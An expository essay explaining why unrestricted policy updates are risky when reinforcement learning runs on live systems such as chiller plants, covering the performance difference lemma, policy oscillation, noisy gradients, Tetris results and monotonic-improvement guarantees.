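# Why unrestricted policy updates are unsafe on live systems

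## Learning on a system that is in use

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and shifts its behaviour towards whatever scored well. Its famous successes came in games, where a program could make its mistakes in a simulation and only its final skill counted. Some programs now learn on systems people already use, such as cooling plants and ride-hailing platforms. Each change to such a program affects the real system immediately, and a change can make the program's behaviour worse.

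### A plant controller and its vocabulary

A chiller plant cools the water that carries heat out of large buildings. It consists of chillers (big refrigeration machines), cooling towers, pumps and valves. Engineers usually program its controller by hand, with rules that switch machines on and off and set a target temperature or flow for each. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes how Google, its laboratory DeepMind and the equipment company Trane let a learning program run two such plants while people continued to use the buildings. One plant served a university campus, and the other served a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic.

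The *state* is what the controller can observe at a given moment. Here it consists of 50 readings, such as temperatures, flow rates and which machines are on, refreshed every five minutes. An *action* is what the controller sends back, here 12 commands that set target values and turn machines on or off. The *reward* is the score for each step. Luo and colleagues used minus the energy the plant consumed in those five minutes, so a higher reward means a smaller electricity bill.

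A *policy*, written π, is the rule the system uses to choose an action in each state. The rule may include some randomness. The engineers' hand-written rules are the *baseline policy*, the trusted policy in use before learning starts. Operators judge any new policy against it.

The *performance* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to earn, with later rewards counting for less:

J(π) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

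E stands for the average over everything left to chance, such as the weather or how many people come in. The *discount factor* γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a kilowatt-hour saved an hour from now counts for about 89% of one saved immediately, and one saved at this time tomorrow for less than 6%. (Luo and colleagues in fact dropped discounting and looked a fixed distance ahead, because facility managers find that easier to understand. The theory mostly uses the discounted form.)

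J scores a policy as a whole. To improve one, a learner needs something finer. The *value* of a state, V(s), is the expected discounted sum of rewards from that state onwards if the plant keeps following π. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the same sum if the plant takes action a now and follows π afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy does on average in the same state. The learning program at the two sites sometimes ran the cooling towers harder than the engineers' rules would have, to get colder water into the chillers. The towers used more power, but the chillers ran more efficiently, and total power use went down. In those states, the colder-water action had a positive advantage over the engineers' policy.

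A *greedy policy* takes, in every state, the action with the highest estimated value.

### Evaluate, then act greedily

These definitions are enough to describe policy iteration, an early and simple method for improving a policy. It alternates between two steps. The first evaluates the current policy by computing Q for every state and action, and the second replaces that policy with the greedy one.

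If the values are exact, the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every state. Suppose the plant acts greedily once and then returns to the old policy. The greedy action has the highest Q in that state, so its Q is at least V(s), the average Q under the old policy. If the plant acts greedily twice before returning, the same reasoning applies at the second state, so two greedy actions are at least as good as one. Repeating the argument indefinitely shows that always acting greedily is at least as good as following the old policy. When there are finitely many states and actions, the procedure also reaches a best possible policy after a finite number of rounds. *Safe Policy Optimization*, a doctoral thesis (Papini, 2020), presents this standard result with the rest of this background.

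That argument holds however much of the policy changes at once, so if the values are exact, changing the controller's behaviour in every state is as safe as changing it in one.

Exact values require a complete description of how the plant responds to every command. Nobody has one, so real learners work with estimates. The program at the two chiller plants carried out a form of policy iteration on the plants themselves. Each day it re-estimated its action values from all the data so far and derived the next policy from the new estimates. A day yields only about 300 data points. The team also had somewhat less than a year of records from the engineers' controller, but that controller is deterministic and many of its commands hardly varied. Neural networks trained on those records often learned to predict energy use from the state alone, ignoring the actions. Their prediction error was still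 low, but they were nearly useless for choosing between actions, which is what a greedy step uses them for. The team caught the problem by changing one command slightly, for instance moving a chiller's target temperature by half a degree Fahrenheit, and comparing the predicted change in energy use with what an expert would expect.

The guarantee no longer holds once either step is approximate. Metelli, Pirotta and colleagues (2021) note in *Safe Policy Iteration* that performance may then oscillate from one policy to the next instead of rising steadily.

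### Safe at the end, or safe throughout

In a simulator, a bad policy halfway through learning does no damage. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2022), in *Smoothing policies and safe policy gradients*, therefore distinguish learning in simulation from learning on the actual system. In simulation, only the final policy has to be safe, and the hard part is ensuring that it remains safe in the real world. If even the last stretch of learning takes place on the actual system, safety has to hold for the entire process, because the learner cannot skip the intermediate policies, most of which will be worse than the final one.

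Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) note in *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* that research code normally has separate environments for training and evaluation. A real plant has no separate training environment, so every exploratory action happens on equipment that is supposed to be doing its normal work.

In most of this literature, a policy is safe if its performance J stays above some threshold, often the performance of the baseline policy. This definition works only if the reward accounts for everything that could go wrong, which Papini and colleagues explicitly assume. That assumption did not hold for the chiller plants, where the reward measured only energy use but the program also had to respect 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the resulting sensor readings. Luo and colleagues had considered including the limits on readings in the reward as penalties, but found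 it very hard to get anyone to say how large the penalties should be. A guarantee about J is therefore useful, but on a plant like this one it covers only part of what the operators care about.

Hard limits with a fallback controller can also catch some bad policies. In *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems*, Lademann, Vincent and colleagues (2026) describe a heating network at a research factory in Darmstadt. The old rule-based controller takes over whenever the temperature in a buffer tank leaves its permitted range (45 to 85 °C during production). This will catch a policy that lets the tank go cold, but not one that burns too much gas while keeping the tank at 60 °C. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues accept that such a watchdog may exist, but they advise against explicitly relying on it.

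### Why not finish learning first?

Many systems can't do all their learning in a simulator before they are installed, most often because nobody has a simulator good enough. The approach does work for some systems. For example, a checkers program that has provably solved the game has nothing more to learn, so it can be tested thoroughly, installed and left unchanged.

Luo and colleagues had no simulator that reproduced their plants accurately. Janjua, Shah and colleagues (2023), who worked with a drinking-water treatment plant in *GVFs in the Real World*, also had none and lacked the resources to commission one. The Darmstadt group built one, at considerable effort, and calibrated it against the real network. In a two-day check, its totals were within 6% of the real network's for electricity and 5% for gas. But several of the fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed ranges,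 which suggested that the model or the measurements were still inaccurate. A policy trained in that simulator kept the real network stable but performed markedly worse than in simulation.

*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a controller that learned on the actuator itself with one that learned only in a model of it, with otherwise identical settings. The controller that learned on the actuator had a 12 to 14% lower tracking error on three of four test signals. On the remaining signal, the two were nearly level, and an ordinary controller with fixed settings beat both by a clear margin. The gain from learning on the actuator is modest and comes from one machine, but it is in the expected direction.

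A good simulator also goes out of date, because equipment wears. Scale, dirt and corrosion build up on a chiller's heat exchangers over months and years and its efficiency sinks, until someone cleans them and it jumps back. Temperature sensors drift away from their calibration. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2017), in *Adaptive Batch Size for Safe Policy Gradients*, start from this observation: a controller that engineers derived from an accurate model still loses performance as the machinery ages, and somebody then has to adjust it by hand. At the water plant the inputs move too. The river runs clear under ice in winter and turns murky in the spring thaw. Janjua and colleagues compared a predictor that went on learning after installation with one that they froze after training on old data, and the one that kept learning did better. (It only predicted sensor readings. It controlled nothing,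 so its mistakes cost nothing.)

A recommender system that keeps suggesting one kind of content can also change what its users like, which makes its training data obsolete. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), a paper arguing that deployed systems should never stop learning, gives Lyft as an example. Each time the ride-hailing platform assigns a driver to a rider, it changes where cars are available for the next request. A concert or a sports final changes demand in ways that past data may not show. In 2021 Lyft introduced a matching algorithm that updates itself from the outcomes of its own matches, and by the company's own figure it adds more than $30 million in revenue a year. Lyft's engineers also admitted that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and before the global launch they tested it by switching back and forth between policies in live service.

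A serious argument for fixed policies is that engineers can test them at length and catalogue their failures before deployment, which they cannot do for a policy that will be different next week. Behdin and colleagues reply that a fixed policy is safe only to the extent that the world stays constant. Its performance degrades until people will no longer tolerate it, someone retrains it, and the cycle repeats. This seems right, but it shows only that keeping a policy fixed has risks, not that continual updating has fewer. Behdin and colleagues themselves recommend constant monitoring and keeping a fallback policy ready. Periodic retraining doesn't avoid the risk of a bad update either, because each retrained policy goes into service on the real system and may turn out worse than the one it replaces. Retraining every six months instead of every day means fewer updates, though each may change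 the policy more.

### Unrestricted updates

An *unrestricted update* is a change of policy with no limit on its size and no check against a drop in performance. The standard example is the greedy step of policy iteration, applied to estimated values. It changes the action in every state where the estimates favour a different one, even when the estimated gain is far smaller than the likely error.

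Luo and colleagues modified the greedy step. Their program estimated values with a group of networks and, except when it was deliberately exploring, marked down actions on which the networks disagreed. It also discarded actions that it predicted would break a limit. Such precautions make a bad day less likely, but none of them checks that tomorrow's policy will use no more energy than today's. That check is slow on a chiller plant because a change in the weather can easily outweigh the difference between two policies, so a single day under a new policy reveals very little. To measure the program's overall savings against the engineers' controllers, Luo and colleagues alternated the two day by day for three months and found savings of about 9% at one site and 13% at the other.

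Unrestricted updates can harm a live system in three ways. They can move the system away from a starting policy known to be safe. They can reduce performance during learning, which wastes energy or money or wears out parts, and a good final policy doesn't undo those losses. Because results are noisy, they can also install a bad policy that looked good.

The proposed answer is *monotonic improvement*: each new policy must perform at least as well as the one it replaces.

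J(π₀) ≤ J(π₁) ≤ J(π₂) ≤ …

If the starting policy π₀ performs above the safety threshold, every later policy should too. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues want this for any production system where a drop in performance would be expensive. A learner that has only estimates cannot guarantee it with certainty, so the methods of Papini and colleagues guarantee it with high probability by controlling how far each update moves the policy and how much data each update uses.

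The chain of inequalities assumes that the plant itself stays the same. Papini's thesis lists among its simplifying assumptions that the environment changes only as a result of the learner's actions. On an ageing plant, the performance of every policy drifts, so the requirement can mean at most that a new policy does no worse than the old one would do today. Energy use could still climb from month to month as the heat exchangers clog, even if every update passed the test.

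## How an update can make a policy worse

A single update that lowers J breaks the chain of inequalities. *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (Kakade and Langford, 2002) gives an exact formula for the difference in J between any two policies. The formula shows what must go wrong for an update to lower J, and why the learner's own data may not reveal the problem in advance.

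### The performance difference lemma

The formula uses the *state distribution* of a policy, written d(s). This is how often the system is in state s when it follows that policy, with later visits counting for less:

d(s) = (1 − γ) × [P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + …]

Here s₀ is the starting state, s₁ is the state one step later, and P is probability. The factor 1 − γ makes the shares of all the states add up to 1.

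The performance difference lemma then reads:

J(new) − J(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × average of A_old(s, a)

The average uses the old policy's advantages, but it runs over the states that the *new* policy visits, weighted by that policy's state distribution, and over the actions it takes there.

The proof is short. Let the new policy run the plant, and add up the discounted advantages of its actions. On average, each advantage equals the next reward, plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the value of the present state. The sum therefore begins:

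[r₁ + γV(s₁) − V(s₀)] + γ[r₂ + γV(s₂) − V(s₁)] + …

The term γV(s₁) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels, and so does every later value. Only r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … − V(s₀) remains. The average of the discounted rewards is J(new). The average of V(s₀) is J(old), because V is the value under the old policy and both policies start from the same states. The weights 1, γ, γ² and so on add up to 1/(1 − γ), which turns the discounted sum into the average in the lemma.

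Exact policy iteration never lowers the expected return J, because a greedy policy built on exact values never takes an action with a negative advantage. An update can lower J only if the new policy takes actions with negative advantages in some states and visits those states often enough for the losses to outweigh its gains elsewhere.

### Averaging over the wrong states

Before an update, the learner has data only from the states that the old policy visits. It can average the advantages over those states, but the lemma uses an average over the states that the new policy would visit, and the new policy has never run.

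Take a system with two states, A and B, and γ = 0.9. The new policy's actions have an advantage of +0.1 in A and −1 in B. The old policy spends 99% of its time in A, so the learner's estimate of the average advantage is

0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × (−1) = +0.089

With 1/(1 − γ) = 10, that promises a rise in J of 0.89. But suppose the new policy's actions in A lead to B far more often, so that it spends half its time in each state. The true average is

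0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.45

and J falls by 4.5.

An action in A can have a positive advantage even if it leads to trouble in B because the new policy can't handle B. The advantage includes the consequences of ending up in B, but it assumes that the old policy, which could handle B, takes over from there.

Every advantage in this example is exact, and only the weights are wrong. A larger sample from the old policy would pin down the figure of 0.089 more precisely without bringing it any closer to −0.45. (A greedy learner with exact values would never choose an action with an advantage of −1. A learner with only estimates may not know that the action is bad, and a policy with few adjustable parameters may have to accept a loss in B to gain something in A.)

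A small update limits how far the state distribution can shift. Kakade and Langford consider a new policy that follows the old one most of the time and a different one with a small probability α. The predicted gain grows in proportion to α, while the error in the prediction grows only with α², so if the predicted gain is positive, a small enough α guarantees that performance improves. Their conservative policy iteration relies on this. At α = 1, the full greedy step, performance can drop a long way.

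### Wrong values in rarely visited states

The lemma also limits the damage that wrong values can do in one greedy step. Suppose the estimated value of every state is within ε of the truth, and the learner acts greedily on these estimates. It may overrate the state that its chosen action leads to by γε, after discounting, and underrate the alternative by as much, so the chosen action can have an advantage as low as −2γε. The lemma multiplies this by 1/(1 − γ), which gives a largest possible drop of

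2γε / (1 − γ)

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198 times the largest error in any state. That state may be one the learner has hardly ever seen, so a low average error on the collected data gives little reassurance.

Errors tend to be largest in those states. Bertsekas (2010) points out in *Approximate Policy Iteration* that a learner has to evaluate a policy on data that the policy generates, and those data underrepresent the states it seldom reaches. The value estimates for these states may be badly wrong, but the next greedy step still uses them. The problem is most severe when the system and the policy involve little randomness, as with the engineers' deterministic controller at the chiller plants.

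Updates can also make a state rare. Kakade and Langford give an example with two states in which the learner initially spends 80% of its time in the first and 20% in the second. Improving the policy in the first state makes the learner stay there more often, so it visits the second state less and learns more slowly there. The share of time spent in the second state falls as low as one in ten million, and performance plateaus for a long time. J does not fall during the plateau, and the calculation uses infinitesimally small steps. But a real learner would have almost no data about the second state by then, so its estimates there could be arbitrarily wrong.

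The usual remedy in simulation is to restart the system from many different states. Kakade and Langford assume that the learner can do this, and acknowledge that it is a much stronger assumption than having only experience that cannot be undone. Operators cannot repeatedly restart a campus cooling plant in arbitrary states. The other common remedy is to add random actions, which can do real harm on a live system.

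Even with plentiful data, the errors that remain in the value estimates can be the ones that affect the policy. A greedy step depends only on the differences between actions, so adding a large constant to every state's value makes all the values badly wrong without changing the next policy. Conversely, Bertsekas warns that least-squares fitting tends to capture the large-scale shape of the values and may lose their much finer dependence on the action. The chiller team had a similar problem with the networks that predicted energy use well while ignoring the commands.

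### The greedy partition

Large systems have too many states for the learner to store a value for each, so it describes each state by a few numbers, called *features*, and estimates the state's value as a weighted sum of them. Learning a value function then means choosing the weights.

Every choice of weights makes some policy greedy, so the space of possible weights can be divided into regions, one for each policy, in which that policy is greedy. Bertsekas calls this the *greedy partition*. Changing the weights within a region does not change the system's behavior, but any change that crosses a boundary, however small, changes the action in at least one state.

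In this picture, policy iteration begins by evaluating a policy, which produces one set of weights. If the weights lie in that policy's own region, the policy is greedy with respect to its own estimated values and the learner stops. Otherwise, the learner switches to the policy whose region contains the weights and evaluates that one. This process ends at an optimal policy when the values are exact, but when they are approximate there may be no policy whose weights lie in its own region. The learner then never stops, and because there are only finitely many policies, it eventually repeats a cycle of them.

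Bertsekas demonstrates this with two states and a single weight. His example uses costs, but it is restated here with rewards and γ = 0.9. In state 1, the learner can try to stay, which succeeds with probability close to 1 and then earns a reward of 1, or it can leave for state 2, which earns nothing. From state 2, the system always returns to state 1 and earns nothing. Staying is the better policy because it is worth about 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 from state 1, while leaving every time is worth 0.

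The feature is 1 in state 1 and 2 in state 2, so a weight of w gives them estimated values of w and 2w. If we ignore the small chance that staying fails, the learner compares 1 + 0.9w for staying with 0.9 × 2w for leaving. It stays if w is below 1/0.9, or about 1.11, and leaves if w is above that.

| Policy evaluated | Fitted weight w | Estimated value of staying | Estimated value of leaving | Next policy |
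|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave | 0 | 1 | 0 | Stay |
| Stay | about 10 | about 10 | about 18 | Leave |

When the learner evaluates leaving, it correctly finds that both states are worth 0 and switches to staying, which is the best policy. It then evaluates staying by fitting the weight mainly to state 1, where the system spends nearly all its time, and finds w ≈ 10. This weight is right for state 1 but raises the estimate for state 2 to 20, when the true value is about 9. Leaving now looks better than staying, so the learner switches back to leaving and earns nothing. It again finds that leaving is worth 0, and the cycle repeats. Performance from state 1 alternates between about 10 and 0 forever.

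Bertsekas (2011), in *Pathologies of Approximate Policy Iteration in Dynamic Programming*, distinguishes deterministic faults, which come from approximating values, from stochastic faults, which come from sampling error. More data will reduce a stochastic fault. This example has no noise, so its fault is deterministic, and the learner would still discard the best policy at every second update no matter how much data it collected.

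*Oscillation* is this jumping from policy to policy, with the weights jumping too. *Chattering* appears when the learner changes its policy before it has finished evaluating the last one, as many practical methods do to save time. Suppose w starts at 0.5 and moves in small steps. Staying is the greedy policy, so w drifts up towards 10. Once w passes 1.11, leaving becomes the greedy policy, and w drifts back towards 0 until it crosses 1.11 again. If the steps shrink over time, w converges to 1.11, which is not a sensible estimate of the value of either policy. A plot of the weight alone would suggest that learning had settled down, while the policy kept switching between the best behaviour and one that earns nothing.

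Small changes to a problem can replace one fault with another. If staying gives a reward of −1 instead of +1, the policy does not oscillate, and the learner keeps whichever policy it started with. A learner that starts by staying will keep receiving −1 forever, because its weight of about −10 makes leaving look even worse. Bertsekas concludes that it is hard to predict when oscillation will happen or what form it will take.

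In theory, oscillating between policies can lead to much worse performance than converging to one. If every policy's evaluation is accurate to within δ, Bertsekas gives a bound of 2γδ/(1 − γ)² on how far the policies can remain below the optimum in the long run. If the policies converge to one, the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, the two bounds are 19,800δ and 198δ. He adds that the larger bound is usually far too pessimistic in practice.

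He also shows that a method called aggregation prevents oscillation. Aggregation estimates the value of each state as a weighted average over groups of states, so raising the underlying values can never lower an estimate, and the policies must settle. However, aggregation limits which value functions the learner can represent. The proof also requires the averaging weights to be the same for every policy, which is not the case when a learner fits its values to the states the current policy visits.

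### Steps that overshoot

Many learners adjust the policy's parameters, which set how likely each action is in each state, instead of taking greedy steps. They move the parameters along the *gradient*, the direction in which J rises fastest, and the *step size* sets how far. The gradient describes J only near the current policy. If J rises and then falls along that direction, a long step can pass the peak and leave J lower than it was before the update.

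In *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* (2011), Wagner argued that greedy oscillation is an extreme case of overshooting. Sham Kakade had already proved that an infinitely long step along the *natural gradient*, which measures distance by how much the policy's behaviour changes, amounts to a greedy step. Wagner extended this result from one step to a whole sequence of updates, for a considerable subset of greedy methods. In the family of policies he uses, always taking the same action in a given state requires infinitely large parameters, so a greedy learner jumps between points at infinity. If the best policy it can represent has to choose randomly among actions, that policy lies at a finite point in between, and every jump passes over it.

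In one of his examples, two decision states look identical to the learner. The only reward comes from going left in the first and right in the second, so a policy that always goes the same way never earns it. A policy that goes left with probability x earns it with probability x(1 − x), which peaks at ¼ when x = ½. Suppose a greedy learner mostly goes left, with a little random exploration. It finds that going right sometimes earns the reward, because it does in the second state, so it switches to going right. It then finds that going left earns the reward, because it does in the first state. Greedy steps keep moving the policy between these two extremes, where it earns almost nothing, while short gradient steps would stop near x = ½.

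In another of his examples, the learner pursues an improvement that does not exist. The evaluation method combines pieces of experience into a sequence of events that looks attractive but cannot happen. When the learner tries to exploit it, the policy visits different states, the data change, and the apparent opportunity disappears. Then the old policy's data return, and the apparent opportunity reappears. The advantages the learner calculated looked good only under the old policy's state distribution.

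Wagner's account also explains why exact policy iteration can take such enormous steps. When the learner observes the full state and has exact values, J keeps rising along the gradient direction however long the step, so there is no peak to overshoot. He suggests using very long steps at first, to find roughly the right direction quickly, and shortening them later. That makes sense in a simulator, but on a live system the plant would have to run under the policies that overshoot.

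### Noisy gradients

A learner also has to estimate the gradient from a limited number of runs, and the estimate may point the wrong way. Kakade and Langford note that an estimate can be accurate in size but still useless for finding the gradient's direction. In one of their examples, two of three actions lead away from the goal, and with 50 states a learner that picks actions at random needs about 10¹⁵ steps to reach the goal for the first time. Until then, it estimates the gradient as zero. That is nearly correct, because the true gradient is tiny, but the learner can't use a zero estimate to decide which way to change the policy.

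In 2017 Papini and colleagues measured how often updates go wrong on a very simple simulated task. The state is a single number between −2 and 2, and the action adds to it. The reward penalises both the distance from zero and the size of the action. The policy has one adjustable parameter θ, and its action is θ times the state plus random noise, whose standard deviation they set to 0.5 or 1. The best value of θ is about −0.59. Learning started close by, at −0.55, and ended after a million runs. They counted the share of updates that did not make the expected performance worse:

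| Step size | Noise 0.5, 10,000 runs per update | Noise 0.5, 1,000 runs | Noise 0.5, 100 runs | Noise 1, 10,000 runs per update | Noise 1, 1,000 runs | Noise 1, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 95.96% | 52.85% | 49.79% | 24.24% | 37.4% | 50.4% |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 73.27% | 51.41% | 100% | 27.03% | 46.08% |
| 0.00001 | 98.99% | 81.88% | 55.69% | 100% | 99.9% | 39.04% |
| 0.000001 | 100% | 83.88% | 58.44% | 100% | 100% | 86.04% |

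With policy noise of 0.5 and a step size of 0.001, the share falls from 95.96% at 10,000 runs per update to 49.79% at 100 runs, about what the learner would get by choosing at random whether to raise or lower θ. The step size is the same, so the likely cause is noise in the gradient.

With policy noise of 1 and 10,000 runs per update, only 24.24% of updates pass at step size 0.001, against 100% at 0.0001. Noise alone is a poor explanation here, because a gradient estimate with the wrong sign does harm at either step size. Overshooting explains it better: the learner often moved in the right direction and went too far. (Some of the contrast may have a duller cause. Shorter steps keep the learner on the slope for longer, where the sign is easier to get right.)

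Papini and colleagues do not sort the results this way. They say that large steps with small batches do badly, as expected, but that the effect is "non-trivial and problem-dependent". Other results in the table support this. With policy noise of 1, the step size of 0.0001 that never failed at 10,000 runs passes only 27.03% of the time at 1,000 runs, so whether a step is too long depends on how much data went into it. With policy noise of 0.5 and 100 runs, even a step of one millionth passes only 58.44% of the time, so shrinking the step does not necessarily make mistakes rare, though it does make each one smaller.

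The table doesn't show how large the drops were, and a hundred tiny losses may matter less to a plant than a single big one. The columns also don't cover comparable amounts of learning, because a million runs allow about 100 updates if each uses 10,000 runs, but 10,000 updates if each uses 100. Still, this is about as easy as control tasks get, and even here a fixed step size that looks reasonable could make three in four updates harmful.

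### What happened in Tetris

For about fifteen years, Tetris was the standard example of a task on which a learner got worse. Most studies described the board by the same 22 features. In an early experiment in 1996, a policy trained with greedy policy iteration improved very quickly at first and then degraded severely. Researchers took this as a case of policy oscillation.

Other methods did not do much better. According to Bertsekas, policy iteration, a policy gradient method and a method based on linear programming all reached average scores between 3,000 and 6,000. Researchers then tried a random search over the weights, which keeps the weights that score well without evaluating any policy's value function. It reached 600,000 to 900,000 with the same 22 features, so the earlier methods had missed far better policies that were available to them. In his 2010 survey, Bertsekas thought the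 cause might be oscillation between poor policies, the difficulty of the game, or a weakness in the whole idea of choosing actions through approximate values.

Wagner disputes the usual interpretation. He ran greedy and gradient methods on the game from a starting policy that scored about 20 points. One greedy version reached around 50,000 in two updates but could not hold that level. He found some of the structure that produces oscillation, but the oscillations mostly died out when he chose the learning settings well. All the methods had numerical problems. To find the weights, the learner has to solve a system of linear equations estimated from data. The system's *condition number* measures how strongly a small error in the equations can affect the solution. In many of his runs it exceeded a billion by the time learning stalled, so an error in the ninth digit could ruin the weights. Discount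 factors close to 1 made both the condition number and the scores worse.

If he is right, the Tetris failure has more to do with estimation error than with the deterministic cycle in the two-state example. Bertsekas uses the simplest possible case, estimating 1/c from noisy measurements of c, to show why such equations take so much data to solve. The number of samples has to be much larger than 1/c², so a c of 0.001 requires far more than a million. More data or a more stable way of solving the equations would help with estimation error, but not with a cycle caused by the features.

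Wagner's evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. He shows that bad conditioning and bad scores occur together, but not how much one causes the other. He also found that making the greedy choice slightly random prevented the degradation, but this is also a known remedy for oscillation, so the result doesn't favour his explanation over the old one. He says only that he doesn't expect oscillation to be the main cause, and he names insufficient exploration as another possible contributor. Whatever the cause, the first few updates in these experiments were a bad guide to the later ones. An operator who saw a score rise from 20 to 50,000 in two updates would have been strongly tempted to stop monitoring the system.

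### Neural networks

Modern learners usually replace the weighted sum of features with a neural network, which can represent far more value functions but does not restore the guarantee of monotonic improvement. *Reliable Critics* (Eshwar, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) notes that this guarantee already fails when values are a weighted sum of features, and describes reliable learning with approximate values as still unsolved after decades of research. It lists divergence and oscillation between worse policies among the known failures of methods that combine approximate evaluation with a greedy step, such as the deep Q-network (DQN).

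Part of the cause appeared in the two-state example, where fitting the value of state 1 pushed up the value of state 2. A network also uses the same parameters for many states, so correcting the estimate for one state can spoil the estimates for others. Eshwar and colleagues describe the result as a mix of overestimates and underestimates, which gives the greedy step no consistent signal.

The greedy step adds its own error because it tends to pick actions whose values the learner has overestimated. Suppose ten actions are all worth exactly 0 and the learner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average. If the learner picks that action and uses the same estimate to judge the resulting policy, it records a gain of about 1.5 when the true gain is 0. DQN uses one set of estimates both to pick actions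 and to judge them, while later methods use a separate set for each. Eshwar and colleagues accept that this markedly reduces the overestimation in practice, but point out that nobody has proved it reliable when the values are approximate.

Their own method keeps the greedy step and changes the evaluation. The new value estimate can't be lower than the previous one anywhere. It also can't be higher anywhere than the result of taking one more step with the current policy and relying on the new estimate after that. This second condition ensures that the estimate never exceeds the true value. Among the estimates that meet both conditions, the method chooses the one farthest from the previous estimate. The result is a lower bound on the policy's performance that never decreases from one update to the next.

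A rising floor is a weaker guarantee than monotonic improvement. If one policy is truly worth 10 with a floor of 4, the next may be worth 6 with a floor of 5, and the theorem still holds although performance has dropped by 40%. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that intermediate policies can temporarily get worse. The floor becomes useful for a live system once it is above the safety threshold, but the theorem does not establish how soon that will be. The version for neural networks penalizes violations of the conditions instead of preventing them, so even the floor is no longer guaranteed. It did hold in their experiments on standard simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart.

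## Leaving a safe starting policy

A controller that has run a building for years without a serious accident has a safety record, which a new policy lacks. Its operators know which states it leads to and that the equipment survived them. Suppose it has run for 365 days without a failure. If the days are independent and equally risky, the operators can be 95% confident that the risk of failure on any one day is below about 0.8%, because a higher risk would very probably have caused a failure by now. They don't need a model of the plant or a list of possible failures to conclude this.

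The evidence that the starting policy is safe applies only to that policy. It extends to a new policy only to the extent that the new policy keeps the system in the same states, and a small change in behaviour can move the system far from them. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) derives an exact expression for how the state distribution changes from one policy to another. The expression implies that if the new policy differs from the old one in a fraction p of its decisions, averaged over the states the old policy visits, it can spend up to γp/(1 − γ) of its time in states the old policy never visited, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, changing one decision in a thousand allows up to 9.9% of the time in such states, and changing one in a hundred allows up to 99%. These are worst cases, and most changes will do much less, but an unrestricted greedy step can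 change every decision at once.

A bad policy can also stay in service for a long time. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) mentions crop management and clinical tests, where a treatment's outcome may take years to appear, and software on many separate devices that nobody can patch quickly.

### Risks that a good average does not cover

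Papini divides the risk of a learning system by its source. *Inherent risk* comes from randomness in the environment, such as pedestrians crossing the road, and no amount of learning removes it. *Epistemic risk* comes from limited knowledge of what the system's actions will do. *Active risk* comes from randomness deliberately added to those actions, usually for exploration.

A baseline policy with a long record has low epistemic risk, at least in the states it visits. A large update raises that risk because it takes the system to states where the learner has no data. The learner can reduce epistemic risk by exploring, but random exploration adds active risk, so the learner can't lower both risks at once on a live system.

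Papini also argues that irreversible damage needs separate treatment, because the usual measure of performance adds rewards together. A policy that loses 1,000 on Monday and gains 1,010 by Friday comes out ahead. An operator might accept that if the loss is wasted electricity, but not if it is an injury. Papini's response is monotonic improvement.

Some states are also impossible to leave. An environment is *ergodic* if some policy can eventually take the system from any state to any other, and Papini notes that most real problems lack this property. Once a learner is trapped, no later improvement to its policy can get it out.

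### The chain argument

The argument for monotonic improvement is that if the first policy performs above the safety threshold and no update lowers performance, then by induction every later policy is above the threshold too. Papini states that calling this safe assumes the first policy is safe by design and the reward encodes every source of risk.

The baseline's record supports the first premise. The second is harder to satisfy, even when the reward includes the full cost of accidents. Suppose the old policy earns 100 a day, but a minor breakdown costs 10 once every 10 days, so it averages 99 a day. The new policy also earns 100 a day and has no minor breakdowns, but once in 10,000 days it wrecks a machine at a cost of 10,000. It also averages 99, so the update satisfies the requirement. A 90-day trial of the new policy would have a 99.1% chance of showing no accident, and the new policy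 would then look better than the old one.

Risk-averse methods replace the average with a measure that gives more weight to bad outcomes. One such measure is the *conditional value at risk*, or CVaR, the average over the worst few per cent of outcomes. For the worst 1% of days, it is 90 under the old policy and 0 under the new one. The same induction works for this measure, and Papini and his colleagues have studied monotonic improvement for a risk-averse objective. However, estimating the worst 1% is difficult when the accident happens once in 27 years and is absent from the data.

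Discounting can also hide slow damage. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute steps, a compressor failure a week from now counts for less than two billionths as much as one today. A policy that saves electricity by wearing out the compressor over a month would score well. A learner that plans over a fixed horizon, as the chiller program did, similarly misses any damage beyond that horizon.

### How the guarantee wears out

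Papini's guarantee of improvement holds with probability at least 1 − δ at each update. If δ is 0.05 and the errors are independent, the probability that 100 updates all keep the promise is

0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.006

or about 0.6%. At the chiller program's rate of one update a day, 100 updates take a little over three months.

After 100 updates, the guarantees for individual updates no longer combine into a useful guarantee for the whole sequence. The plant may still be safe. An update that breaks its guarantee may lower performance only slightly, and a later one may recover the loss. Methods built on worst-case assumptions may also fail much less often than δ allows.

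To limit the risk across many updates, an operator can set a failure probability for the entire sequence and divide it among the updates. If each of 100 updates has a failure probability δ of at most 0.0005, the chance of any failure is at most 5%, whether or not the errors are independent. If the number of updates has no limit, δ can shrink with each one. For example, setting δ to 0.05 × 6/(π²k²) for update k, where π is the number 3.14…, makes the total exactly 0.05 and gives the 100th update about 0.000003. Such small values of δ require only moderately more data, because the amount needed for these guarantees typically grows with the logarithm of 1/δ.

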